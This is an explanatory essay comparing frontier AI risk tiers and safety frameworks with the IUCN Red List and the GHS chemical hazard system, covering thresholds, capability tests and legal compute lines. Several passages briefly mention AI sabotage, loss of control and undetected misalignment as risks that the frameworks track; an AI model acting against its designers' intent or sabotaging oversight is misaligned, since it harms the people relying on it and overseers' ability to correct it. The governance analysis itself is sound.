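# What AI risk tiers can learn from how extinction risk and chemical hazards are classified

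## What do the three systems classify, and who does the classifying?

An AI risk tier is a category that determines which safeguards or limits apply to a model. Developers or lawmakers define the tiers in advance. The idea is only a few years old, but two older systems do a similar job in other fields. The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts species by their risk of extinction. The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), a United Nations model that countries adopt into law, sorts chemicals by the harm they can do. All three systems need thresholds, the values or conditions that separate one category from the next.

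Their categories have quite different effects, as a whale, a solvent and a language model can show.

In December 2026 IUCN moved the sei whale from Endangered to Vulnerable, one step down its scale. Commercial whalers had devastated the species in the twentieth century. IUCN estimates that the population has grown from about 15,000 mature animals in the mid-1970s to about 45,000 (Nitnaware, *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*). The move changes the evidence that governments, treaty bodies and funders consult when they decide what to protect, but it doesn't change any law.

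Methanol, a common industrial alcohol, is in Category 3 for acute toxicity by mouth under CLP, the European Union regulation on classification, labelling and packaging that implements the GHS. Because of this classification, anyone who sells methanol in the EU must print a skull and crossbones on the label, with the word "Danger" and the phrase "Toxic if swallowed", and must give professional buyers a safety data sheet.

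Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to someone building a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company had not established that the model needed that tier. For this tier, Anthropic tightened security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and added more filters against weapons-related requests.

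### Hazard and risk

Hazard is a thing's capacity to cause harm, regardless of exposure. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm given exposure, use and safeguards. The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2011) relates them in a formula, hazard × exposure = risk. The formula shows that reducing either factor reduces the risk, and is not meant for calculation. A sealed drum of methanol in a warehouse and an unlabelled bottle of it in a kitchen present the same hazard but very different risks.

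GHS categories measure hazard. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes the system into American workplace law, and under OSHA's *Health Hazard Criteria (Mandatory)* classification depends only on a chemical's intrinsic hazardous properties, with a few exceptions. Pressure and temperature can matter for some physical hazards, and a chemical needs no classification if conclusive data show that it is not biologically available, meaning that it cannot reach the tissues it would harm. Otherwise, exposure is considered after a chemical has its category, when an authority may weigh the likelihood of harm in deciding what information or other precautions a particular use requires. For example, workers in a drug factory may need hazard labels and data sheets, while the patient gets a leaflet about risks that a regulator has already judged acceptable at the prescribed dose.

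The Red List measures risk. IUCN's guidelines for assessors (2024) describe a category as an assessment of extinction risk under current circumstances, and tell assessors to apply the criteria regardless of any conservation work under way. Hunting, habitat loss and protection can therefore all affect a species' category. A whaling ban can help move the sei whale to a lower-risk category, whereas storing methanol securely does not change its hazard classification. Expected changes also count. IUCN raised the emperor penguin to Endangered in April 2026, citing a projection that changes in sea ice would halve the population by the 2080s (*Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change*, 2026).

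It would be a little too neat to say that assessors calculate the probability of extinction. Only one of the Red List's five criteria calls for that calculation. The other four work from symptoms such as a shrinking population or a small range, and the probability stays implicit. It is also hard to check afterwards. Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, in *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, point out that a listing may prompt the very rescue that keeps the species alive, so its survival cannot prove the listing wrong. (They rely on other evidence instead, including simulated populations and retrospective assessments of species whose fate is known.)

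*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that grew out of an expert meeting at Oxford, defines AI tiers as categories of expected harm, which is a measure of risk. But it notes that developers have mostly measured capabilities instead. They usually do this with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in areas where its abilities could cause serious harm. For example, a test might compare how far people get towards synthesising a dangerous biological agent with the model's help and how far they get with an ordinary internet search.

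That is much closer to hazard. The result does not show how many people want to make such an agent, whether they can get the equipment, or whether the developer's filters will stop them. A tier of expected harm would need a probability, which no capability test provides. In the memo's illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Developers understandably use the tests anyway because they are fairly simple to run and avoid shaky estimates of likelihood and severity. Caputo and colleagues want numerical estimates where the evidence supports them, and think cybersecurity is a promising place to start. They consider severity very difficult to estimate for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its designers' or users' intent.

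The distinction matters most when deciding whether safeguards should lower a model's tier. Precautions don't affect a chemical's category. Caputo and colleagues allow that some mitigations could move an AI system into a lower tier. But if the tier also determines which safeguards a model needs, a model could reach a lower tier because of its safeguards and then no longer be required to keep them. Similarly, Akçakaya and colleagues report that some improvements in a species' category have caused controversy because people feared for the conservation measures that had led to them.

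### The categories

The Red List has nine categories, which IUCN defines roughly as follows.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Extinct | No reasonable doubt that the last individual has died |
| Extinct in the Wild | Survives only in captivity, in cultivation or well outside its past range |
| Critically Endangered | Extremely high risk of extinction in the wild |
| Endangered | Very high risk of extinction in the wild |
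| Vulnerable | High risk of extinction in the wild |
| Near Threatened | Close to qualifying for one of the three categories above, or likely to qualify soon |
| Least Concern | Evaluated, and not close to qualifying |
| Data Deficient | Assessed, but with too little data for a place on the risk scale |
| Not Evaluated | Not yet assessed |

"Threatened" covers the categories Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. A species can be listed as Least Concern even after losing most of its historical numbers, because the category means only that extinction is less of a worry for that species than for others.

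Unlike a species, which gets one place on one scale, a chemical gets a separate rating for each type of hazard it poses. The GHS divides hazards into classes by their nature (such as flammable liquid, carcinogen or acute oral toxicity), then divides each class into categories by severity, with Category 1 the worst. The 2011 edition had 16 classes of physical hazard, 10 of health hazard and 2 of environmental hazard. Methanol, for example, is in Category 3 for acute toxicity and Category 2 for flammability. The United Nations warns against comparing category numbers across classes, so these ratings don't show that methanol is more flammable than it is poisonous.

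Countries may also adopt only part of the UN system. The American rules, for example, use four of its five categories for acute oral toxicity. A country that adopts a hazard class must keep the most severe category and may not change the cut-off values of the categories it adopts.

AI developers publish their tiers, and the safeguards each tier requires, in policies called frontier safety frameworks. These frameworks resemble the GHS more than the Red List in that developers tend to consider areas of danger such as cyberattack and biological weapons separately, so a model can be worrying in one area but not in another. The GHS gives more serious hazards lower numbers, but AI tiers can run the other way. Anthropic's Level 3, for example, is more serious than its Level 2.

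### Where the systems came from

IUCN began listing species by extinction risk in the early 1960s, in what became the Red Data Books. By the 1980s its Species Survival Commission, a network of species experts, wanted a more objective and consistent method, and in 1987 it put Georgina Mace, then at the Zoological Society of London, in charge of designing one. She and her colleagues published a proposal in 1991. Hundreds of commission members tested and revised it, and IUCN's council adopted the new system and its numerical criteria in 1994. Assessors then applied the criteria to all birds and, by 1996, to all the mammals that taxonomists recognised. That year's IUCN congress heard concerns about how well the criteria worked for commercially exploited marine species. After a review, IUCN published revised criteria in 2001, which are still in force.

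By October 2025 the list held 172,620 species, of which 48,646 were threatened, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025). That is 28% of the assessed species, but the figure can't be applied to all species because those assessed are far from a random sample. Vertebrates make up 38% of them, and assessors have reached only a tiny fraction of arthropods and fungi. By July 2026 the number of assessed species had grown to 175,909, according to Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026). Botanic Gardens Conservation International's *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (2026) reports that a further IUCN update in December included more than 1,300 assessments of trees.

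The GHS was created to solve a trade problem as well as a safety problem. A chemical could count as flammable, or as a cause of cancer, in one country and not in another, so exporters had to keep track of the differences and print different labels. The 1992 UN Conference on Environment and Development called for a single system by 2000, "if feasible". Negotiators started from American, Canadian and European rules and the UN's own recommendations on transporting dangerous goods. They finished in 2001, a year late, and the first edition came out in 2003. One of their agreed principles was that harmonisation should not reduce existing protection. A UN committee has revised the text regularly since then, and Trace One's *Europe*, a bulletin from a software vendor, dates the eleventh revised edition to 12 September 2025.

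AI tiers have a much shorter history and are not based on a common text. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and in 2025 a draft EU code of practice for general-purpose AI called for tiers. Caputo and colleagues found that the resulting approaches were divergent and sometimes incompatible. Chemical labelling was in roughly the same state before 1992.

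### Who decides

Thousands of scientists around the world, most of them unpaid, write the Red List assessments, with a small central staff that Akçakaya and colleagues describe as overstretched. Anyone who knows a species and completes the online training can contribute, and reviewers check the work. IUCN accepts a species as threatened only if the assessor states which criterion it meets, and the assessor must cite published data or make the data available, so an outsider who doubts a listing can check the reasoning.

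Chemical suppliers usually classify their own products, a practice known as self-classification. The supplier gathers and reviews the relevant data, then decides whether the chemical is hazardous and how severe the hazard is. American rules do not require the supplier to run new tests, and for many hazard classes the criteria leave room for expert judgment. The United Nations designed the GHS to permit self-classification, and says it relies on information from suppliers because there are too many chemicals for any authority to regulate each one individually. The EU makes exceptions for some substances, such as methanol, by fixing a harmonised classification in law that every supplier must use.

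AI developers usually classify their own models too. The practical reason for self-classification applies less well to AI, since frontier models are few enough that an authority could plausibly examine each one. But an outside body would lack access and information. A developer can test a model before anyone else has seen it, and Caputo and colleagues want classification to start before training, based on forecasts of what the model will be able to do. They also think a developer can know only so much by itself, and suggest that government AI safety institutes supply information about threats in the outside world.

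A larger difference is that the chemical supplier applies thresholds that a UN committee drafted and a government adopted, while the AI developer has generally written its own. Caputo and colleagues call setting these thresholds an important political question, and noted in June 2025 that governments were leaving it to the companies.

### What a category costs

The Red List has no legal force, and IUCN tells readers not to use it to set priorities, because priorities also depend on costs, logistics and the chance of success. Governments still draw on it when listing protected species in national law and proposing changes to the treaty on trade in endangered wildlife. Companies use it to assess how their operations affect biodiversity. Donors consult it before allocating money, so a species' category can have financial consequences even though IUCN attaches none to it.

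Once a country has adopted the GHS, a chemical's category determines the symbols and warnings on its label and informs its safety data sheet, and other rules can refer to the category. An AI tier can affect a company's business more, since it may require expensive security, restrict what the model will do for customers, or hold up its release.

Costs like these create pressure because categories put sharp cutoffs on continuous quantities. Extinction risk and toxicity are both continuous, and IUCN acknowledges this about extinction risk when it defends its thresholds as necessarily subjective. Near a threshold, a small change in an estimate can greatly change what somebody has to pay or do. The estimate usually involves judgment, such as which study to trust, how to treat an ambiguous result, or whether to test again, so it can drift towards the cheaper category even if nobody falsifies anything.

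Parties prefer different classifications depending on their interests. A conservation programme may have reason to fear a lower category for its species, while a fishing company may welcome one. A chemical supplier will generally prefer the milder label. For an AI developer, a lower tier means fewer obligations and perhaps an earlier launch, and the same company may have written the threshold, run the test and interpreted the score.

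## How are frontier-model risk tiers defined today?

Most AI risk tiers are defined by a single sentence. A typical threshold specifies how much help a model would give a certain kind of person with a certain kind of weapon, and a model crosses it when the developer decides that the description fits. Few of these descriptions include a number, and even fewer specify a test.

### Two frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, sets four thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel kinds. The other two cover AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and AI systems that automate research and development.

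Anthropic now uses these thresholds instead of the AI Safety Levels to plan for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy's first version required safeguards at each level, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic still uses the level names for protections it already runs, such as the Level 3 protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. It found a fixed list of controls too rigid for future capabilities, and now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained.

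The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are nearly the same for known weapons but differ for novel ones. For novel weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its present ones, extended to more kinds of request. Its recommendation to the industry is probably security near the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND, which should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic won't commit to the industry recommendations on its own, because it thinks that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. That may well be right, but a model can then cross the novel-weapons threshold without Anthropic being bound to the safeguards it believes are needed there.

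OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards more closely to tiers. It tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. OpenAI dropped its old "low" and "medium" levels because it had not used them in its decisions.

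OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August 2026 that the company would revise the framework. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach Critical, for cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold, so a model at Anthropic with the same hacking skills would not have crossed a threshold because of them, although it might have crossed one for other reasons.

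### The same danger in different words

Developers differ less over biological weapons, which makes this a good area for comparing developers' wording. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) also has a threshold here, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. The framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

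| Threshold | What the model makes possible | Terms with some anchor | Terms left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons | Training: for example, an undergraduate science or engineering degree | "Significantly help"; "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| OpenAI, High | Novices create known biological or chemical threats | Comparison: unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Novice: anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
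| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift (2025) | Actors with low to medium resources get help that adds to expected harm | Comparison: a set of reference scenarios | How much added harm is enough; what counts as a severe scale |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team designs and deploys a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | Team: for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs. Specialists: hundreds, say. Harm: COVID-19 or worse. Comparison: the best AI models of 2023 | "Functionally substitute" |
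| OpenAI, Critical | An expert develops a new and highly dangerous threat, or a model with laboratory equipment makes a regulated or new one by itself | Danger: comparable to a new agent in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control. Autonomy: no human intervention | "Enable"; "highly dangerous" |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds are similarly worded but would classify some models differently. A model that could guide a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen, but couldn't help spread it, might cross OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns creating the threat. The same model might stay below Anthropic's threshold, which also requires help with deploying the weapon.

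The upper thresholds differ more. If a model connected to laboratory robots could make a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish without human intervention, OpenAI would place it at Critical, its highest tier. Anthropic's upper threshold covers only novel weapons, so this model would presumably cross only the lower one.

The measured effect also depends on the baseline, so the same experiment could show a large effect under one framework and a small one under another. OpenAI measures help against the tools of 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. A trial that gave its control group today's search engines, which often return AI-written answers, would therefore understate the help relevant to OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic compares with the best models of 2023 for novel weapons and gives no comparison year for known ones.

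The frameworks also set no threshold for "significantly". Suppose 20% of people using an ordinary internet search complete the key steps of a laboratory protocol, and 30% of people using the model do. One developer could call the ten-point gain significant and another could call it modest, without either misreading its own framework. A bigger trial would estimate the gain more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether ten points is enough to count as significant.

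Anthropic's footnotes show that a developer can define its terms more precisely. "A small number of specialists" is vague, but "e.g., hundreds" rules out five and fifty thousand. The comparison with COVID-19 similarly narrows the scale of harm. These are examples rather than cut-offs, but an outsider could use them to argue that Anthropic had misclassified a model. That argument would be much harder to make from a word like "meaningful".

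Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm, as Caputo and colleagues recommend. Applying it strictly would require estimating the probability of harm, which capability tests can't do.

### Numbers for AI research

The firmest numbers in the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks concern the automation of AI research, perhaps because the companies can observe their own researchers.

Anthropic will treat its research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic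 efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so "effective" scale grows 9 times. In a year at double speed, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times.

OpenAI sets its Critical threshold for self-improvement at either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a much larger speedup than Anthropic's threshold requires. A model meets the speedup condition if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. (A model reaches the High threshold much earlier, when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.) Anthropic's twofold figure and OpenAI's fivefold figure use different baselines, so they are not strictly comparable. But a threefold speedup could plausibly cross Anthropic's threshold and still fall well short of OpenAI's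 Critical threshold.

Both thresholds are hard to apply, even though each includes a number. There is no agreed unit for overall AI capability, so "twice as fast" depends on the measure used. Anthropic also has to separate the effect of automation from the effects of more staff and more computing power. In July it clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI tools, and it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

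### What the tests decide

Neither company's framework contains a test score that would put a model over a biological threshold.

OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

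The framework does not list the indicative scores, however, and the scores alone don't determine the tier. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them alongside other evidence and makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". It can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership can then accept or reject the group's recommendations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, criticized the framework for containing almost nothing about the evaluations and referred readers to the system cards, the reports that OpenAI publishes with its models.

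On some tests, a low score is also more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer textbook questions about a pathogen probably can't help anyone make one, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to help, because making a weapon takes more than textbook knowledge. OpenAI acknowledges this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators. As models improve, they pass more of these easy-to-run tests, so more of the decision depends on judgement.

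Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance in October 2024. It now makes a new case in each periodic risk report, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on misaligned AI on eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that Anthropic's precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Readers can dispute each claim separately, which is an advantage over a bare verdict, but no particular test result obliges Anthropic to change its assessment.

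xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 ties deployment to a published number. It allows deployment only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about subjects such as biological weapons. Anyone with the list of queries could check the result. But the number measures how well the refusals work, not how dangerous the model is without them. A very dangerous model with a good filter would pass, and anyone who stole the model could remove the filter. Chemical hazard classification, by contrast, rates methanol by its own properties, such as toxicity, and not by how securely it is bottled.

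### Legal lines

Laws use much harder numbers, mostly to decide which developers and models they cover.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold as having systemic risk.

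For most language models, a developer can estimate the figure before training starts:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (word fragments), which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the European threshold but well below California's. SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning.

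California also considers company size, requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also applies to large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

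These lines determine who has duties. They are not risk tiers, although "systemic risk" sounds like one. They don't measure whether a model can help make a pathogen, and a model at ten times the compute line does not, for that reason alone, need stronger safeguards than a model just above it. Chemical law makes a similar distinction. REACH, the EU regulation that requires companies to register chemicals, applies once a company makes or imports a tonne of a substance a year, but tonnage is not treated as a measure of toxicity.

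Compute is somewhat related to capability, since bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and it is practical to use because a developer knows it early. The relation weakens as training methods improve, because the same ability takes fewer operations, and a developer near the threshold may have reasons to arrange its training to stay under it. Revenue has no relation to what a model can do. A revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork, which is a sensible aim, but a company with $400 million in revenue could train the same model as one with $600 million. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework, unlike its document for regulators, doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds.

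Some of the same legal texts call for risk tiers but leave developers to define them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for tiers based on model capabilities. These tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current capabilities. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they set and assess their capability thresholds, and it allows but does not require multiple tiers. Neither text specifies where a biological risk tier should begin.

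OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy both. It has three tiers each for CBRN weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. It has none yet for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI considers its approach exploratory. In the CBRN table, Tier 1 covers models that offer little more than a search engine does or give minor help to experts. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word.

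In its document for regulators, OpenAI kept the same biological thresholds but lowered the minimum harm in its definition by a factor of twenty or more. The Preparedness Framework covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The document for regulators, following California's law, includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A reasonable defence is that a model able to help a novice make a pathogen could cause harm on either scale. But keeping the thresholds unchanged suggests that nobody derived them from the amount of harm in the first place.

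OpenAI describes its CBRN tiers as quantifying capabilities and its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", but the only number in either set of tier descriptions is the year 2021. The highest cyber tier, Tier 3, has nearly the same wording as the Critical threshold that Astra met in September, so Astra should also meet Tier 3. If the Code requires a tier that has not been reached, as it appears to, OpenAI needs to add a Tier 4.

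### Proposals for common tiers

In the Oxford memo, Caputo and colleagues propose that developers define tiers by quantitative estimates of risk where the evidence allows. Where it doesn't, developers should describe scenarios, meaning particular ways a model could lead to harm. They should use capabilities alone only when they can do neither. Most current tiers are based on capabilities, the least preferred option, with occasional elements of a scenario, such as the well-funded team of recent PhDs in Anthropic's definition.

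*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is more accepting of capability thresholds but proposes basing them on risk thresholds. A risk threshold would set the maximum acceptable risk, such as a yearly probability of a given number of deaths. Developers would use it to work out which capabilities are too dangerous without further safeguards. They would then base most decisions on those capabilities, because current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide a release directly. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk. Under this scheme, when OpenAI changed its definition of harm, it would have had to at least check whether its capability thresholds should move.

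The two proposals differ fairly little in practice today. Both would have developers attempt risk estimates, and both expect developers to rely heavily on capabilities while those estimates remain poor. Caputo and colleagues would let a good estimate define the tier as soon as one exists, while Koessler and colleagues would give estimates a more direct role as they become more reliable.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* in 2025. The report discusses how to choose which risks to track and where to place thresholds, but it does not set common thresholds for the Forum's members.

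There is a decent case for that restraint, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's experience with its first policy. The policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before scaling took a model over a threshold. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year, it found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that no available technique could predict one with confidence. A common standard written in 2023 might have committed every developer to that same buffer. Anthropic also argues that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

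Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would like third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It also wants governments to harmonise their standards of evidence.

The case for experimenting is much stronger for tests than for definitions. Testing methods are immature, and companies will learn more by trying several. Better tests won't show whether a threshold about novices should include deploying the weapon, or whether the comparison year should be 2021 or 2023, but the companies could easily settle both questions by agreement.

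## How does the Red List draw its category boundaries?

Red List category boundaries are usually numbers, with instructions for measuring them, whereas AI tier boundaries are usually described in words. IUCN (2012) sets out five criteria, labelled A to E, each with its own thresholds for Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered.

### The five criteria

Criterion A covers species whose numbers have fallen greatly or soon will. B covers species with a small range, C covers small populations that are shrinking, and D covers populations so small that they are in danger even without a decline. E uses a calculated probability of extinction. Population counts include only mature individuals, roughly those able to reproduce.

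| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fall in numbers over 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer | 30% or more | 50% or more | 80% or more |
| A, if the causes have clearly stopped and are understood and reversible | 50% or more | 70% or more | 90% or more |
| B. Extent of occurrence (with further conditions) | Under 20,000 km² | Under 5,000 km² | Under 100 km² |
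| B. Area of occupancy (with the same conditions) | Under 2,000 km² | Under 500 km² | Under 10 km² |
| C. Mature individuals, with a continuing decline | Under 10,000 | Under 2,500 | Under 250 |
| D. Mature individuals, whatever the trend | Under 1,000 | Under 250 | Under 50 |
| E. Probability of extinction in the wild | 10% in 100 years | 20% in 20 years or five generations | 50% in 10 years or three generations |

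Under criterion A, assessors can measure a past population decline, project a future one, or use a period that spans both. The emperor penguin population, for example, is projected to halve, which meets the 50% threshold for Endangered.

Criterion B has two measures of range. Extent of occurrence is the area inside a boundary drawn around all the places where the species lives, including any unsuitable land in between. Area of occupancy is the part of that area where the species occurs. Because many island species have always had small ranges, a species must also meet two of three conditions to qualify as threatened: few locations or severe fragmentation, a continuing decline, and extreme fluctuations. "Few" means at most ten locations for Vulnerable, five for Endangered and one for Critically Endangered.

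For criterion C, the decline must either reach a set rate (10% in ten years or three generations for Vulnerable) or be accompanied by another risk factor, such as having all the mature individuals in one group. Species can also qualify under criterion D, but only as Vulnerable, if they live in a tiny area or very few places and a plausible event could quickly bring them close to extinction.

### One frog, five results

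A hypothetical forest frog has a generation length of five years, so three generations take 15 years. Fifteen years ago there were 10,000 mature frogs, and now there are 6,000. A boundary around all their sites encloses 4,000 km², of which they occupy 600 km². They live in four separate logging concessions, which companies are clearing one at a time.

- **A:** The population has fallen by 40% and the logging continues. The frog is Vulnerable, because 40% is above the 30% threshold and below the 50% one.
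- **B:** The extent of occurrence is under 5,000 km². The frog also has fewer than six locations and a shrinking habitat, which makes two of the three further conditions, so it is Endangered. Its area of occupancy would have made it only Vulnerable.
- **C:** There are fewer than 10,000 mature frogs, and the decline is much faster than 10% in three generations. The frog is Vulnerable.
- **D:** Six thousand is far above 1,000. Four locations might be few enough for the second route, but clearing one concession at a time is unlikely to bring the whole species to the brink quickly. The frog does not qualify as threatened.
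- **E:** A computer model of the population gives a 6% chance of extinction within 100 years. That is below 10%, so again the frog does not qualify.

The frog goes on the list as Endangered. A species needs to meet only one criterion, and it is placed in the highest category it qualifies for. The full listing would read "Endangered B1ab(iii,v)", which means that the classification is based on extent of occurrence, few locations, and declines in habitat and in mature individuals.

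### Why not take an average?

Suppose we score each of the frog's results as 0 for no threatened category, 1 for Vulnerable, 2 for Endangered and 3 for Critically Endangered. The average is (1 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.8. The two zeros would bring the frog below Vulnerable, even though its range alone qualifies it as Endangered.

IUCN compares its approach to that of emergency-room doctors, who concentrate on a patient's most severe symptoms. A good result on one criterion doesn't offset a bad result on another. Each criterion detects a different sign of risk, and some species will never meet certain criteria however close to extinction they come. For example, a tree species with 40 mature individuals left, all on one cliff, wouldn't qualify under criteria A or C if its numbers hadn't declined in a century. It would meet only one of the further conditions under B, too few to qualify. Criterion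 D would still make it Critically Endangered because its population is so small, which seems right, since one landslide could wipe it out.

Averaging would also require results for all five criteria, and few species have enough data for that. Criterion B needs no population count, which helps explain why, as Akçakaya and colleagues report, assessors use it more than any other. The highest-category rule lets them use whichever criteria the data allow. If they can't apply any, they may classify the species as Data Deficient.

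### Where the numbers come from

The official text states that "no formal justification" exists for the threshold values. Such a justification is hardly possible, because extinction risk is continuous. A frog species that has lost 29% of its population is in practically the same danger as one that has lost 31%. Ecological evidence can show that faster declines are more dangerous, but not where one category should stop and the next begin. IUCN therefore says that the thresholds have to be subjective and that only practical considerations can settle them.

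One such consideration is whether the categories sort species usefully. If nearly every species were Critically Endangered, or almost none were, the category would tell conservationists very little. In groups that assessors have covered completely or sampled at random, the share of species in each threatened category is neither negligible nor overwhelming. (This argument wouldn't carry over to AI. A regulator has no reason to want a reasonable share of models in the top tier.)

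The thresholds also depend on what people can measure in time. The highest threshold in criterion A is 90%, because a species could go extinct before anyone listed it if the threshold were closer to 100%. The lowest is 30%. It was 20% in the 1994 rules, but IUCN raised it to distinguish real reductions more reliably from the natural fluctuations of many populations. The other thresholds are spread roughly evenly between these two.

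AI developers could choose numbers on similar grounds. There is no theoretical reason to call a ten-point gain in a laboratory trial "significant", or to start Vulnerable at a 30% decline. A developer that publishes only the word "significant" has to make that subjective choice again for every model. If it published a ten-point threshold in advance, it would make the choice once, before seeing the results.

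### A number needs its measurement

Publishing a number isn't sufficient either, because the way people measure a thing can change the result enormously. To estimate area of occupancy, assessors lay a grid over a map, count the squares where the species occurs, and multiply by the area of a square. IUCN's guidelines show what happens to a single distribution as the squares get bigger:

| Width of square | Area of square | Occupied squares | Area of occupancy |
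|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 48 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |

The measured area grows with the grid size because bigger squares include more empty ground, even though the animals are in the same places. If the units are kilometres, the species is within the Endangered range on the 2 km grid (24 km²) and the Vulnerable range on the 32 km grid (1,024 km²).

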